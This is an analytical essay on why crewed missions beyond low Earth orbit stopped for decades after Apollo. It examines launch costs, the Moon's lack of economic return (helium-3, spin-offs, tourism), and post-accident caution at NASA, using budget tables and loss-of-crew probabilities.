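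NASA couldn't simply fly the Shuttle more often. After each mission, technicians had to inspect tens of thousands of heat-resistant tiles and remove the engines for maintenance. The Louisiana factory that made the fuel tanks could produce at most 24 a year, too few for the 25 to 30 flights needed to break even. NASA also needed many customers to bring down the cost of each flight, but it couldn't attract them until flights were cheap.

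NASA ended up with a Shuttle that couldn't go to the Moon and hadn't made reaching orbit cheaper. In 2010 an additional Shuttle flight cost about $409 million, or some $14,000 for each kilogram it could carry. Russia's single-use Proton and Soyuz rockets cost less than half as much per kilogram.

### How much of the bill is launch

A rough calculation shows how much difference cheaper launches could make to a lunar programme. An Apollo Saturn V put roughly 140 tonnes into Earth orbit, including the partly full rocket stage that then pushed the crew towards the Moon. The table gives several estimates of the cost of launching that load and compares them with Dreier's projection for Artemis, about $105 billion from 2017 to its first landing in 2028.

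| Launch cost used | Per kilogram, 2025 dollars | 140 tonnes | As a share of $105 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle, average over the programme | about $90,000 | $12.6 billion | 12% |
| Shuttle, one additional flight | about $21,000 | $2.9 billion | 3% |
| SpaceX's Falcon 9 | about $3,000 | $0.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Free | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The Falcon figure is an advertised price of around $70 million divided by the 22.8 tonnes that the rocket can lift if SpaceX doesn't recover the first stage. The real price per kilogram is somewhat higher, because the advertised price assumes that SpaceX does recover the stage, which reduces how much the rocket can carry. But even at twice the price, launching the load would cost less than 1% of the Artemis total.

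So at today's prices, making launches free would save almost nothing on a first landing. Nearly all the money goes on developing the rocket, capsule, landers and spacesuits, and on the people who do that work. Free rockets would have saved a larger share of Apollo's budget, because that budget included the rockets' development. Launch vehicles made up 36% of Dreier's $25.8 billion total, so without them Apollo would still have cost more than $16 billion.

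However, the comparison understates the Shuttle's disadvantage, because it sets one mission's cargo against the cost of a whole programme, which needs several flights. The Shuttle would also have needed about six launches to carry 140 tonnes, which would have taken more than a year at its usual rate. Ten such loads would cost $126 billion at the Shuttle's average cost, more than the whole of Artemis up to the landing, but about $4 billion at Falcon prices. The fall from Shuttle to Falcon prices could therefore matter a great deal to a programme that kept flying, while any further fall would matter much less.

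Someone who blames launch cost could also argue that it raises other costs. When every kilogram is expensive to launch, engineers spend years making spacecraft light, which makes them harder to design and test. Cheap launches would let engineers use heavier, simpler parts, so some of the remaining 99% might shrink too. This seems plausible, and Heiss and Morgenstern expected something similar for satellites. But the savings would take time to appear, because engineers have to design the spacecraft around the cheaper rocket from the beginning.

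### An expensive rocket made the first trip

Launch prices have fallen, but the cheaper rockets were not what took people beyond low Earth orbit again. SpaceX first flew the Falcon 9 in 2010, later learned to land and reuse its first stage, and has now launched it more than 700 times. Nobody left low Earth orbit for almost sixteen years after that first flight, and when Artemis II did, it flew on the SLS. If high launch costs had kept people near Earth, crews should have left orbit again soon after prices fell, and on the cheaper rockets.

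NASA's Inspector General estimated in 2021 that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, excluding development. The SLS rocket accounted for $2.2 billion of that, and the Orion capsule and ground facilities accounted for the rest. The version that launched Artemis II can lift about 95 tonnes into low Earth orbit, so the rocket alone costs around $23,000 per kilogram, seven or eight times the Falcon price. That is close to the cost per kilogram of an additional Shuttle flight, perhaps because Congress told NASA to build the rocket from Shuttle parts.

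The defence of NASA's choice of the SLS is that the cheap rockets were too small. No Falcon could send Orion to the Moon unaided, and when Congress ordered the SLS in 2010, nobody was selling a cheap heavy rocket. That may excuse the choice, but it means that the return to the Moon didn't depend on cheap launches. The government accepted a very high launch cost because it had other reasons to go.

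The cost of the whole programme fits the return to the Moon better. Artemis is much cheaper than Apollo, at $105 billion against $290 billion, and Dreier reports that NASA has spent an average of only about $6 billion a year on it. He attributes the lower cost to the commercial launch industry, fixed-price contracts and the facilities that NASA already had. He describes Artemis as "a casual stroll turned into a jog", and thinks its modest funding helps explain why it has taken so long.

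The $105 billion total is too low, since Dreier starts counting in 2017 and work on Orion and the SLS began years earlier. By 2019, NASA had spent $17.5 billion on the SLS and $16.6 billion on Orion, according to Dreier's earlier article. But even if we add all of that, Artemis would cost only about half as much as Apollo.

A lunar programme can therefore fit into an ordinary NASA budget if the government is willing to wait. This helps to explain how Artemis survived without the emergency funding that Kennedy obtained, but it makes cost a weaker explanation for the long gap. Over those 53 years, NASA received around a trillion dollars in today's money, enough for several programmes the size of Artemis. Going to the Moon was too expensive only because NASA was also paying for other programmes, mainly the Shuttle and the space station.

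### Visiting and staying

People who think cheap launches are decisive can reasonably reply that launch prices matter more for staying on the Moon than for visiting it. A visit needs only a few launches, which the government can treat as an exceptional expense, but a base needs food, fuel, spare parts and new crews every year it is occupied. If a base needed ten Saturn-sized loads a year, launching them at the Shuttle's average cost would take five times NASA's budget, while launching them at Falcon prices would take about a sixth of the budget.

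This explains why nobody built a lunar base in the 1980s, when NASA could barely afford to send people into orbit, but not why nobody even visited for 53 years, since a visit was affordable at much higher prices. Cheap launches make a base possible, but someone still has to want one enough to pay for everything the rocket carries.

SpaceX's Starship is supposed to make it affordable to stay. The company had spent more than $15 billion on the rocket by May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both stages, which nobody has yet managed with an orbital rocket. It discards the upper stage of its Falcon 9 on every flight.

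Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. One of the ship's six engines failed on the way up, and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to three, KERA News' *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026) reports. On the next flight, on 13 November, the ship circled the Earth 14 times in about 22 hours, released 26 satellites and came back to the launch tower, where mechanical arms caught it. But SpaceX lost the booster, and Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company has never recovered both stages from the same flight. The heat shield isn't fully reusable yet either, which was also one of the Shuttle's problems.

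Starship also has to refuel in orbit to reach the Moon, because getting into orbit uses up most of its propellant. NASA and SpaceX plan to launch several tankers to fill a depot in orbit, which will then fill the lander. The propellant is extremely cold and gradually boils away, so the longer the tanker flights take, the more of it will be lost. In March 2024 SpaceX tried to move propellant between two tanks inside a single ship. ExecutiveGov's *SpaceX Conducts 3rd Flight Test of Starship Human Landing System* (2024) quotes a NASA manager, Jeremy Kenny, as saying that nobody had tried to store and transfer such propellant in orbit on this scale. Moving it from one ship to another is harder, and The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) reports that the lunar Starship had still not demonstrated refuelling after the November flight.

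Blue Origin's lander also needs refuelling in space, so NASA can't avoid the problem by choosing that company. But refuelling can wait until the landing itself, because neither lander needs the extra propellant for the Artemis III test near Earth, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026).

Refuelling also makes launch cost important again, even for a visit. Starship's tanks hold well over 1,000 tonnes of propellant, several times what a whole Apollo mission weighed in orbit. Launching that much at Falcon prices would cost more than $3 billion per landing. The plan makes financial sense only if Starship flies often and needs little work between flights, which is what NASA once expected of the Shuttle. SpaceX has an advantage NASA lacked, because its satellite internet business, Starlink, needs constant launches. That lets SpaceX spread its fixed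 costs over many flights without depending on Moon missions.

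## The view that exploration brought no economic return

On this view, crewed exploration beyond low Earth orbit stopped because it earned nothing. Apollo crews brought back rocks for scientists to study, but no cargo that anyone wanted to buy in quantity, and nobody lived on the Moon who needed goods or services from Earth. SpaceX, by contrast, can afford to launch constantly because people on Earth pay for Starlink. An activity that earns nothing lasts only as long as a patron will pay for it, and by 1970 the US government had lost interest in funding lunar exploration.

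A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines policymakers looking at the first few hundred kilograms of Moon rock and asking, "OK, now what?" It takes the cancelled landings as a sign that they had no answer.

### Satellites had customers

Communications satellites did have paying customers. The first commercial one, Early Bird, began relaying telephone calls and television across the Atlantic in 1965, while NASA was still testing Apollo hardware. Telephone companies and broadcasters paid to use it and then wanted more capacity. The industry didn't depend on presidential support, and it kept growing through the 1970s and 1980s, even after flights to the Moon had stopped.

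Navigation satellites are a slightly different case, because the US government pays for the Global Positioning System (GPS) and gives the signal away. But the armed forces wanted it for their own use. They first used it to navigate over oceans and featureless land, and later for guiding bombs and parachuting supplies, according to the National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), a study of the reasons for sending people into space. So a service can bring a return without making a profit, as long as somebody uses it and would miss it.

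Neither kind of satellite needed astronauts. The National Research Council acknowledges that the satellite industries grew out of early government work on rockets and spacecraft, but thinks these industries gained little, if anything, from human spaceflight.

The Air Force considered sending its own crews into space. In the 1960s it worked on a winged spacecraft called Dyna-Soar and on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, where it hoped to test ideas such as orbiting command posts and surveillance stations. The government cancelled both, the laboratory a month before Apollo 11 landed. They had cost too much and run into technical trouble, and as automatic satellites improved, the military could find no compelling need for a crew. The military therefore had ample money and an obvious interest in space, but after close study it decided against human spaceflight even in low Earth orbit.

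### Spin-offs

NASA's supporters often reply that Apollo paid for itself indirectly, through inventions that companies later put to other uses. The agency has published a yearly collection of these spin-offs since 1976, including scratch-resistant lenses, water purifiers and better insulation. The inventions count as a return on going to the Moon only if they are worth more than what the same engineers would have produced on other projects.

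Several researchers have tried to put a figure on the benefits. The National Research Council reviewed the best-known attempts:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midwest Research Institute, 1971 | Estimated the return on all federal research and applied it to NASA | $7 for every $1 spent |
| Chase Econometrics, 1976 | Modelled the effect of NASA's research on the national economy | 43% rate of return |
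| Mathematica, 1976 | Valued NASA's contribution to four technologies | $7 billion |
| Henry Hertzfeld, 2002 | Followed 15 companies that sold products based on NASA's life-science research | $1.5 billion added to the economy |

NASA's supporters quoted the first figure for years, but it can't show that space research was a better investment than other research, because the Midwest researchers assumed both had the same return. Congress's auditors, the GAO, thought the Chase study might overstate the benefits.

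Mathematica, which had also studied the Shuttle, used a more convincing method. It estimated how much the economy gained from getting each of four technologies a year or two sooner than it otherwise would have. Integrated circuits accounted for $5 billion of the $7 billion total. Economists accepted this result more readily, but the study covered only successful technologies, so it doesn't measure the return on the whole programme.

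The 15 companies Hertzfeld studied were also successes. They added $1.5 billion to the economy, which looks excellent given that NASA had spent only $64 million on the research behind their products and the companies about $200 million of their own. But NASA spent roughly $3.7 billion on life-science research between 1958 and 1998, more than twice what the companies added. Other companies presumably benefited as well, so this comparison is incomplete, but it shows how much the estimated return depends on whether you count the research that never became a product.

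Most of these studies have the problem that NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at their work and might have grown anyway. In a newer study, *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what any space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries and counties already working on those things, which were likely to get NASA money because of skills they had before the space race began. They compared the growth of these industries and counties with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

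Kantor and Whalley said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50%. But they detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. The contractors got bigger without becoming much more productive, and the effects didn't look any larger by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. The usual figure for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

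The 30-cent figure may be unreliable, because Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* put it at $1.60. Such a large revision suggests that the figure is sensitive to how economists calculate it. But in the draft they compared the $1.60 with estimates of $1.80 to $2 for other spending, so the Moon money did no better than ordinary government spending in either version. The figures also cover only manufacturing in large urban counties, and Kantor and Whalley warn in the draft that the data miss any benefits from NASA's own laboratories, universities or other parts of the economy.

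Even if spin-offs were worth a lot, they gave nobody a reason to pay for Apollo 18, because the companies that benefited didn't owe NASA a share of their sales. A maker of scratch-resistant lenses, for example, owes it nothing. Many of the inventions came from developing the hardware, and flying it again would have added fewer. A government that wanted more spin-offs could have got them by developing a spacecraft for low Earth orbit or by funding research on the ground.

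### What the Moon might sell

Helium-3 is the lunar product closest to having a market. This light form of helium is very rare on Earth, but the solar wind has deposited it in the Moon's soil. Present demand comes from makers of refrigerators that cool quantum computers to a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero. Enthusiasts have long hoped to use helium-3 as fuel for fusion power stations, but none are operating yet.

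In May 2025 Interlune, a start-up in Seattle, announced its first commercial customer, Maybell Quantum, which agreed to buy thousands of litres of helium-3 for delivery between 2029 and 2035 (Choucair, 2025, *Maybell Quantum Secures Helium-3 Supply from Interlune for Scalable Cryogenics*). The US Department of Energy agreed to take three litres by April 2029, according to the space journalist Leonard David. The Finnish refrigerator maker Bluefors placed a larger order, for up to 10,000 litres a year from 2028 to 2037. That deal is worth more than $300 million, according to CIM Magazine, a mining publication.

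So a lunar business now has customers other than governments, though they have ordered something that nobody has yet extracted on the Moon. NASA is paying Interlune $6.9 million to heat soil on the Moon and measure the gases it releases, which will be the first such attempt. Ex Terra's *NASA Awards $6.9 Million Contract for First-Ever In-Situ Lunar Volatile Gas Measurements* gives the date as 2028, when deliveries to Bluefors are supposed to begin.

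The sums involved are also small by the standards of lunar flight. If Bluefors takes the full amount, it would pay $300 million in total, or about $30 million a year, which is less than half the price of a Falcon 9 launch. A single Artemis crew launch would cost more than a century of these payments. The 10,000 litres of helium-3 gas delivered each year would weigh only about 1.3 kilograms. At about $3,000 a litre, or more than $20 million a kilogram, bringing it home could make sense. But the gas makes up only some parts per billion of the soil, and Interlune would probably have to process more than 100,000 tonnes of soil a year to fill this one order. Reim's *Helium-3 Contract Marks Major Symbolic Shift In Lunar Economy* illustrates the company's plan, which consists of robotic harvesters, return capsules and solar arrays. To make a profit, Interlune would need very cheap machines and many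 more buyers, and helium-3 from nuclear reactors on Earth would have to stay scarce.

The newsletter Moon Monday reports that another private customer, Magna Petra, has given ispace Europe a $22 million contract to carry an instrument on a small rover. The contract is real business for ispace, but Magna Petra, which also hopes to mine helium-3, is itself waiting for a lunar market to appear.

Water ice near the Moon's poles would have buyers only in space, where crews could drink it or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket propellant. NASA describes lunar resources as a way of supporting astronauts who are already living and working on the Moon. Ice might make a base cheaper to run, as one analysis cited in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) found, but somebody needs another reason to build the base. Lunar propellant would also have to cost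 less than propellant launched from Earth, which becomes harder as launch prices fall. Nobody knows how much of the ice is usable, and Japan's government is paying for an orbiter to map it.

Tourism is the only lunar business that has to send people. In 2012 a company called Golden Spike, led by former NASA officials, offered to land passengers on the Moon two at a time for $750 million each, but it never flew anyone. It expected its first launch to cost $7 billion to $8 billion, according to Scientific American's *Luna-Trips*. Tickets for five flights would have brought in $7.5 billion, about the cost of the first launch alone.

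Private groups had planned lunar projects before. In 1971 the Committee for the Future publicised a lunar expedition, Project Harvest Moon, after a brokerage firm had analysed its finances. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Luna City revisited* (1994) described plans for an entirely private Moon base called Artemis, the name NASA later gave its own lunar programme. Neither project went ahead. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa came closer to being a real customer when he booked a Starship flight around the Moon in 2018, but he cancelled in 2024 because the rocket wasn't ready. Tourists have been paying to visit low Earth orbit since 2001, in spacecraft whose development governments largely funded. A lunar tourism business would probably need government funding too.

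In 2014 the National Research Council called mining space for materials to use on Earth "highly speculative" even with robots, and thought that sending people would make it even less viable. Interlune's contracts are some evidence that the council underestimated robotic mining, but they don't strengthen the case for sending crews.

### Seven reasons for sending people

The council's committee considered economic benefit as one of seven rationales for human spaceflight. It asked the public for ideas, read almost 200 papers and collected suggestions on Twitter, but found only arguments that people had been using for years.

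It called five of the rationales pragmatic: the economy and technology, national security, national standing and international relations, education and inspiration, and science. The other two, which it called aspirational, were the survival of the species and a shared human destiny to explore. Only the aspirational ones require people to go into space. A government can pursue any of the pragmatic ones by spending the money on something else.

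The committee concluded that human spaceflight had clearly stimulated economic activity and helped to create new products, but that nobody could reliably compare its returns with those of other government research. It warned against taking this as proof that there was no benefit. It also doubted that results from the 1960s would apply again, since NASA's share of federal research spending had fallen from nearly 30% in 1967 to about 4.5% in 2009.

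The committee found that no single rationale seemed to justify human spaceflight, although it thought the rationales might be strong together. It suspected that supporters usually offered several because nobody found any one convincing alone. That would make a programme hard to defend at budget time, because many officials may see some value in it, but each can find a cheaper way to get the part they care about.

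### Robots and crews

Robots are usually a cheaper way for scientists to explore, because they don't need food, air or a trip home. Many people also prefer robots when they hear about the saving. In a 2003 poll, Americans favoured crewed missions by 52% to 37%. In 2004, a different pollster told respondents that robots would be more affordable before asking which they preferred, and they favoured robots by 57% to 38%, according to the National Research Council.

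In the best-known reply, *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2012) points out that the Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 kilometres in three days, while the rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4 kilometres on Mars. Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of samples from more than 2,000 spots. Three Soviet robots brought back 0.32 kilograms from three spots. China's two robotic missions have since returned about 3.7 kilograms, more than ten times the Soviet total but only 1% of the Apollo total.

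People are also better at noticing something odd and going over to look at it. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, thought that a person could do most of what a rover does in a day in under a minute. Researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a remote-controlled rover at a crater in the Canadian Arctic, and estimated more cautiously that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive per hour.

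Crawford concludes that crews are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robots and only 10 to 100 times as expensive. The comparison isn't quite fair, because he mostly measures efficiency as work per hour or per day, and scientists don't pay for exploration by the hour. A rover that takes eight years to drive as far as astronauts drove in three days may still be a bargain. By his own figures, Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 money, against about $1 billion for the two Mars rovers together. The samples Apollo brought back are his stronger argument, since no robot has collected anything like them at any speed. When he wrote, scientists were still publishing work based on Apollo at least as fast as work based on the rovers, though the astronauts had spent a total of only 12.5 days on the Moon.

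Crawford makes a better point about who paid. Adding science to Apollo cost about $387 million in 1972 dollars, or 1.2% of the programme. Per landing site, that was less than the cost of any robotic Mars mission he looked at. The government was going to the Moon anyway, so scientists could do research there for very little extra money, and he advises them to do the same with the next such programme. But this also gives the economic view a good deal of support, because science accounted for about 1% of the cost, and science funding could not cover the other 99% when the government lost interest.

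Scientific value wasn't enough to save even one extra Moon landing. It would have cost about as much in real terms as the Curiosity rover, or $2.5 billion by Crawford's estimate, which looks like good value for another hundred kilograms of well-chosen rock.

Robots didn't replace astronauts on the Moon either. After a Soviet craft collected samples there in 1976, nothing made a soft landing until China's Chang'e 3 in December 2013. If governments had stopped sending crews because machines could do the same work for less, they should have kept sending the machines. The argument that machines are a better value may become stronger, though. *Space Development and Space Science Together* suggests that a robot may soon do as much science per hour as a person, for far less money. It bases its case for crews on building industry in space instead.

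### Governments paid for orbit anyway

The Shuttle and the space station are the hardest cases for the economic view to explain. Neither made a profit, yet the United States flew the Shuttle for thirty years, and crews have lived on the station continuously since 2000. If governments stop paying for programs that earn no profit, they should have stopped paying for these.

One answer is that crewed flight in orbit at least promised a return. NASA could show the White House a forecast that the Shuttle would save billions of dollars on satellites, but nobody could produce one for the Moon. The space station offered a laboratory for work in weightlessness, and the National Research Council notes that companies including Merck and Procter & Gamble have put money into experiments there. The promise of savings may well have helped the Shuttle win approval in 1972. But the government kept flying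 the Shuttle until 2011, although the savings had plainly failed to appear by the mid-1980s.

Much of what governments got for their money was political. American officials wanted Russia in the station partnership partly to keep employing Russian rocket engineers who, after the Soviet collapse, might otherwise have helped other countries build missiles. They also wanted to protect jobs at home. Another article in The New Atlantis, a fierce criticism of Apollo's legacy, argues that once the race was over, the space programme became "a white-collar jobs program" for the places where Johnson had put its factories and test sites.

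A lunar programme could also have provided all of this. It would have employed many of the same people in the same states, and Russia could have joined it. The lack of profit therefore can't explain why governments paid for crews in low Earth orbit but not beyond it. It also can't explain why the United States changed its mind, since the Moon was no more profitable in 1961 than in 1970.

The lack of economic return does explain why nobody else took over. If the government had abandoned communications satellites in 1970, telephone companies would have had good reason to keep them going. When it stopped sending crews to the Moon, rockets and crews trained to fly them remained, but no company could have earned back the cost of a launch.

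## The view that accidents made the programme too cautious

Crewed flight in low Earth orbit continued after two fatal Shuttle accidents. Challenger broke up just after launch in January 1986 and Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. In his book *Safe Is Not an Option* (2013), Rand Simberg argues that the American reaction to such deaths has kept people close to Earth. Simberg is an engineer who once managed projects at Rockwell, the company that built the Shuttle's orbiters. He thinks NASA used to treat astronauts like test pilots and now treats them more like "national treasures", a phrase that PJ Media's *Rand Simberg Explains Why Safe Is Not An Option* (2014) borrows from a science fiction writer.

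He argues that the country values spaceflight too little to accept deaths for it, so NASA has to show that it is doing everything possible to prevent them. As Ground Based Space Matters' *Blue Collar Space and the Omnipresence of Risk* (2018) explains his reasoning, the agency therefore keeps adding requirements that cost real money but reduce risk by amounts nobody can measure. Officials have little reason to remove a requirement, because they would be blamed for an accident that followed but not for a mission that never flew. On this view, another death became politically intolerable after Challenger and Columbia, and the requirements multiplied until ambitious missions were too slow and expensive to approve.

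Simberg points out that Americans accept many more deaths in activities they consider important. A review of his book *Safe Is Not an Option* in The Space Review repeats his figures for the Navy and Marine Corps, which lost more than 8,500 crew members in nearly 12,000 aircraft accidents between 1949 and 1988. That is over 200 deaths a year, yet hardly anyone suggested that the two services should stop flying.

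The Challenger and Columbia accidents cannot have ended Apollo, because they happened thirteen and thirty years after the last Moon landing. NASA had also lost a crew before the first landing, when a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1 in January 1967. It flew its next crew 21 months later. Two months after that, it sent Apollo 8 to the Moon on a type of rocket that had never carried anyone and had lost two engines on its previous flight.

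Simberg accepts that NASA took more risks during the Moon race, and thinks a more important goal would make it bolder again. If he is right, caution is partly a result of the loss of purpose, and a country that badly wanted to go to the Moon would tolerate the danger. His view adds to the other explanations only if caution then stopped missions that the government would otherwise have flown.

### Apollo 13 and the last two landings

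An earlier version of the argument does fit the dates. Once the United States had won the race to the Moon, losing a crew could undo some of the benefit of winning. In April 1970, an explosion on Apollo 13 nearly killed three astronauts.

Most of the decisions that ended Apollo came before the Apollo 13 explosion. The two cancellations of September 1970 came after it, and some people at NASA were worried about the danger. Robert Gilruth, who ran the agency's crewed spaceflight centre in Houston, later recalled arguing that NASA should stop the missions because it was bound to lose a crew if it kept going. But NASA's shortage of money is enough on its own to explain the two cancellations.

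The explosion had a clearer effect on Nixon. Logsdon writes that Nixon became emotionally involved in the astronauts' fate and began to fear that later crews would die. He would probably have ended the flights at once, but he didn't want the country to look as if it was quitting after a problem. In Logsdon's judgement, the accident "only added risk avoidance to lack of interest".

Nixon had been willing to take a bigger political risk in July 1969. He had planned a nine-day world tour to follow Apollo 11, and a disaster would have spoiled it. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, later said he had been "scared to death" of a fiasco and had wondered whether the president knew the odds. *Politics, Apollo, Ed David and Richard Nixon* (Pearlman, 2005) quotes the passage from Heppenheimer's history. Lunar flights were no more dangerous two years later, but Nixon had less to gain from them and an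 election was coming.

In 1971 Nixon tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17. The Space Review's article on Logsdon's book says Nixon feared the effect of an accident in an election year. Edward David, his science adviser, gave a similar account in a 2005 talk that Pearlman quotes. David said NASA planned to launch Apollo 17 about a month before the November 1972 election, and that he suggested postponing it until December. He argued that Apollo 16 would fly too early to affect the result much.

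David was speaking more than thirty years later, and he may have misremembered the schedule. In the online discussion that Pearlman started, one space enthusiast recalled that NASA had already moved Apollo 17 to December 1972 as part of its revised plans in the autumn of 1970. Another looked through the published diaries of Nixon's chief of staff and found nothing about the election and the two flights, though he complained that the index was poor. David's claim to have moved the launch is therefore less certain than his account of Nixon's fear, which Logsdon's research supports.

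Weinberger, who talked Nixon out of cancelling the flights, relied mainly on the argument about national prestige and never mentioned an accident. Perhaps he knew about Nixon's fear and thought it wiser not to write it down, or perhaps his own office wanted the cuts only to save money. Either way, concern for prestige had stopped Nixon from quitting after Apollo 13, and it helped to save the flights again. Apollo 17 lifted off on 7 December 1972, a month after Nixon won re-election.

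The fear of losing a crew therefore nearly ended Apollo two landings early, but both missions flew. There is little sign that this fear affected the more important decision to build nothing that could go to the Moon after those missions.

### What the Shuttle disasters changed

Caution may still have helped to keep people in low Earth orbit later, and both disasters disrupted NASA. No Shuttle flew for 32 months after Challenger, or for nearly 30 months after Columbia. When Discovery launched in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off its fuel tank, the same kind of failure that had led to the loss of Columbia. NASA waited almost another year before the next flight.

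The two groundings together lasted just over five years, or about a tenth of the gap between Apollo 17 and Artemis II. They were also expensive, since most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed. At roughly $3 billion a year in 2008 dollars, five years comes to about $15 billion, or a little over $20 billion today. That is about a fifth of Dreier's projected cost for Artemis up to its first landing. Engineers needed some of the time to fix real faults, though, so excessive caution doesn't account for the whole sum.

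After the Challenger accident, the Shuttle lost many of the customers who were supposed to make each flight cheaper. President Ronald Reagan announced in August 1986 that it would no longer launch commercial satellites, and the military moved most of its own satellites back to single-use rockets. NASA had hoped to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but after the accident it never flew more than eight in a year.

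NASA also cancelled Shuttle-Centaur, a plan to carry a rocket stage full of liquid hydrogen in the Shuttle's cargo bay, because it considered the stage too dangerous to fly with a crew. The stage would have sent the Galileo probe to Jupiter. Galileo had to wait until 1989 and use a weaker stage, so it took six years to reach Jupiter, flying past Venus and Earth to gain speed. In this case, caution after an accident clearly reduced what NASA could send beyond low Earth orbit, but Galileo carried no crew.

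After Columbia, NASA used the Shuttle almost entirely to finish the space station. The Space Review's *A second look*, a hostile review of Simberg's book, explains that people had begun to ask whether experiments in weightlessness were worth the risk that Columbia's crew had taken. The one exception was a flight to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancelled it in January 2004 because a damaged Shuttle at Hubble couldn't reach the station for shelter. Scientists and members of Congress objected, and his successor reinstated the flight, which took place in 2009 with a second Shuttle ready on another launch pad in case the crew needed rescuing. NASA accepted the danger once enough people had insisted that Hubble was worth it.

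Most Americans wanted to keep flying the Shuttle even after astronauts died. When Gallup asked whether the country should continue the programme, about 80% said yes in 1986, shortly after Challenger, and 82% did in 2003, shortly after Columbia. Sympathy for the dead may have raised both figures, and supporting the Shuttle isn't the same as supporting a trip to Mars. But politicians who wanted to keep flying had little reason to fear the voters. In 1987 NASA ordered a replacement orbiter, Endeavour, for nearly $2 billion.

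Accidents do not seem to have made ambitious missions unthinkable, because presidents kept proposing them. George H. W. Bush called for a return to the Moon and a mission to Mars three years after Challenger, and George W. Bush did the same less than a year after Columbia.

### The Columbia board

The Columbia investigators thought NASA had been too careless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how foam had struck the Shuttle on earlier flights that returned safely, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to finish the core of the space station by February 2004. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* notes that the investigators kept finding parallels with Challenger, which managers had launched despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the booster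 rockets from working.

This weakens Simberg's argument, because if NASA had spent the years after Challenger obsessed with safety, it should have been better at noticing the next problem. The Space Review's critic makes a similar point, and says NASA routinely trades safety against cost, schedule and spacecraft capability. The critic writes as a NASA insider and has an interest in defending the agency, but the board's findings support the claim. An organisation can still be both slow and careless if it spends its effort on paperwork and misses the real danger. In that case the problem is badly chosen precautions, and accepting more deaths wouldn't fix it.

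The board also looked at why the Shuttle was still flying. It found that for three decades no national mandate had given NASA "a compelling mission requiring human presence in space", that the government had failed to replace an ageing vehicle, and that NASA had been trying to do too much with too little money. Logsdon was a member of the board, so this finding doesn't independently confirm his account of the Nixon years. But O'Keefe agreed that NASA lacked a compelling motive. According to a Reuters story carried by NASA Watch (2003), he said the day after the report came out that nothing now compared with the Cold War threat that had driven the agency in its early years.

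One recommendation of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board does support Simberg. The board wanted the design of the Shuttle's replacement to give crew safety overriding priority, ahead of low cost or reusability. NASA then chose a separate rocket for crews, Ares I, partly because it forecast that the rocket would lose only about one crew in 2,000 flights. The government cancelled Ares I after NASA had spent billions of dollars on it. So Simberg's claim that caution makes spacecraft expensive is plausible, but nobody has separated the cost of the safety requirements from the other costs of Ares I, Orion or the SLS, and there is no good estimate of how much caution adds.

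### How likely a crew is to die

Engineers measure a mission's danger by its loss-of-crew probability, the chance that the crew dies on a given flight. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

If flights are independent and each has the same chance *p* of losing its crew, the chance that *n* crews all survive is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. At the Shuttle's rate, the chance of at least one loss in ten flights is about 14%.

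NASA sets two limits on this number for a new spacecraft. According to The Space Review, any system riskier than the "threshold" is unacceptable, while the "goal" is a safer level that NASA wants for long-term use. A spacecraft between the two may fly as long as NASA keeps making it safer.

For the first two Artemis landings, the threshold is 1 in 40 for the part of the mission at the Moon and 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports both figures and an estimate that Apollo crews faced odds of 1 in 10. The table also includes NASA's requirement of 1 in 270 for the commercial capsules it uses to reach the space station.

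| Flights | Chance of losing the crew on each | Chance of at least one loss in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial capsules, NASA's limit | 1 in 270 | 4% |
| Shuttle, actual record | 1 in 68 | 14% |
| Artemis landings, limit for operations at the Moon | 1 in 40 | 22% |
| Artemis landings, limit for the whole mission | 1 in 30 | 29% |
| Apollo, estimate | 1 in 10 | 65% |

NASA is therefore willing to take about nine times as much risk on a Moon landing as on a trip to the station, and more than twice as much as Shuttle crews actually faced. It asks for a mission three times as safe as Apollo, but an agency that found another death unthinkable wouldn't adopt a limit that allows a 29% chance of at least one fatal accident in ten landings.

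None of these numbers is very precise. The Shuttle had only two losses, so its true average risk could plausibly have been anywhere between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. All nine crews that Apollo sent to the Moon came back, which is consistent with the estimate of 1 in 10, because at those odds there was a 39% chance that all nine would survive.

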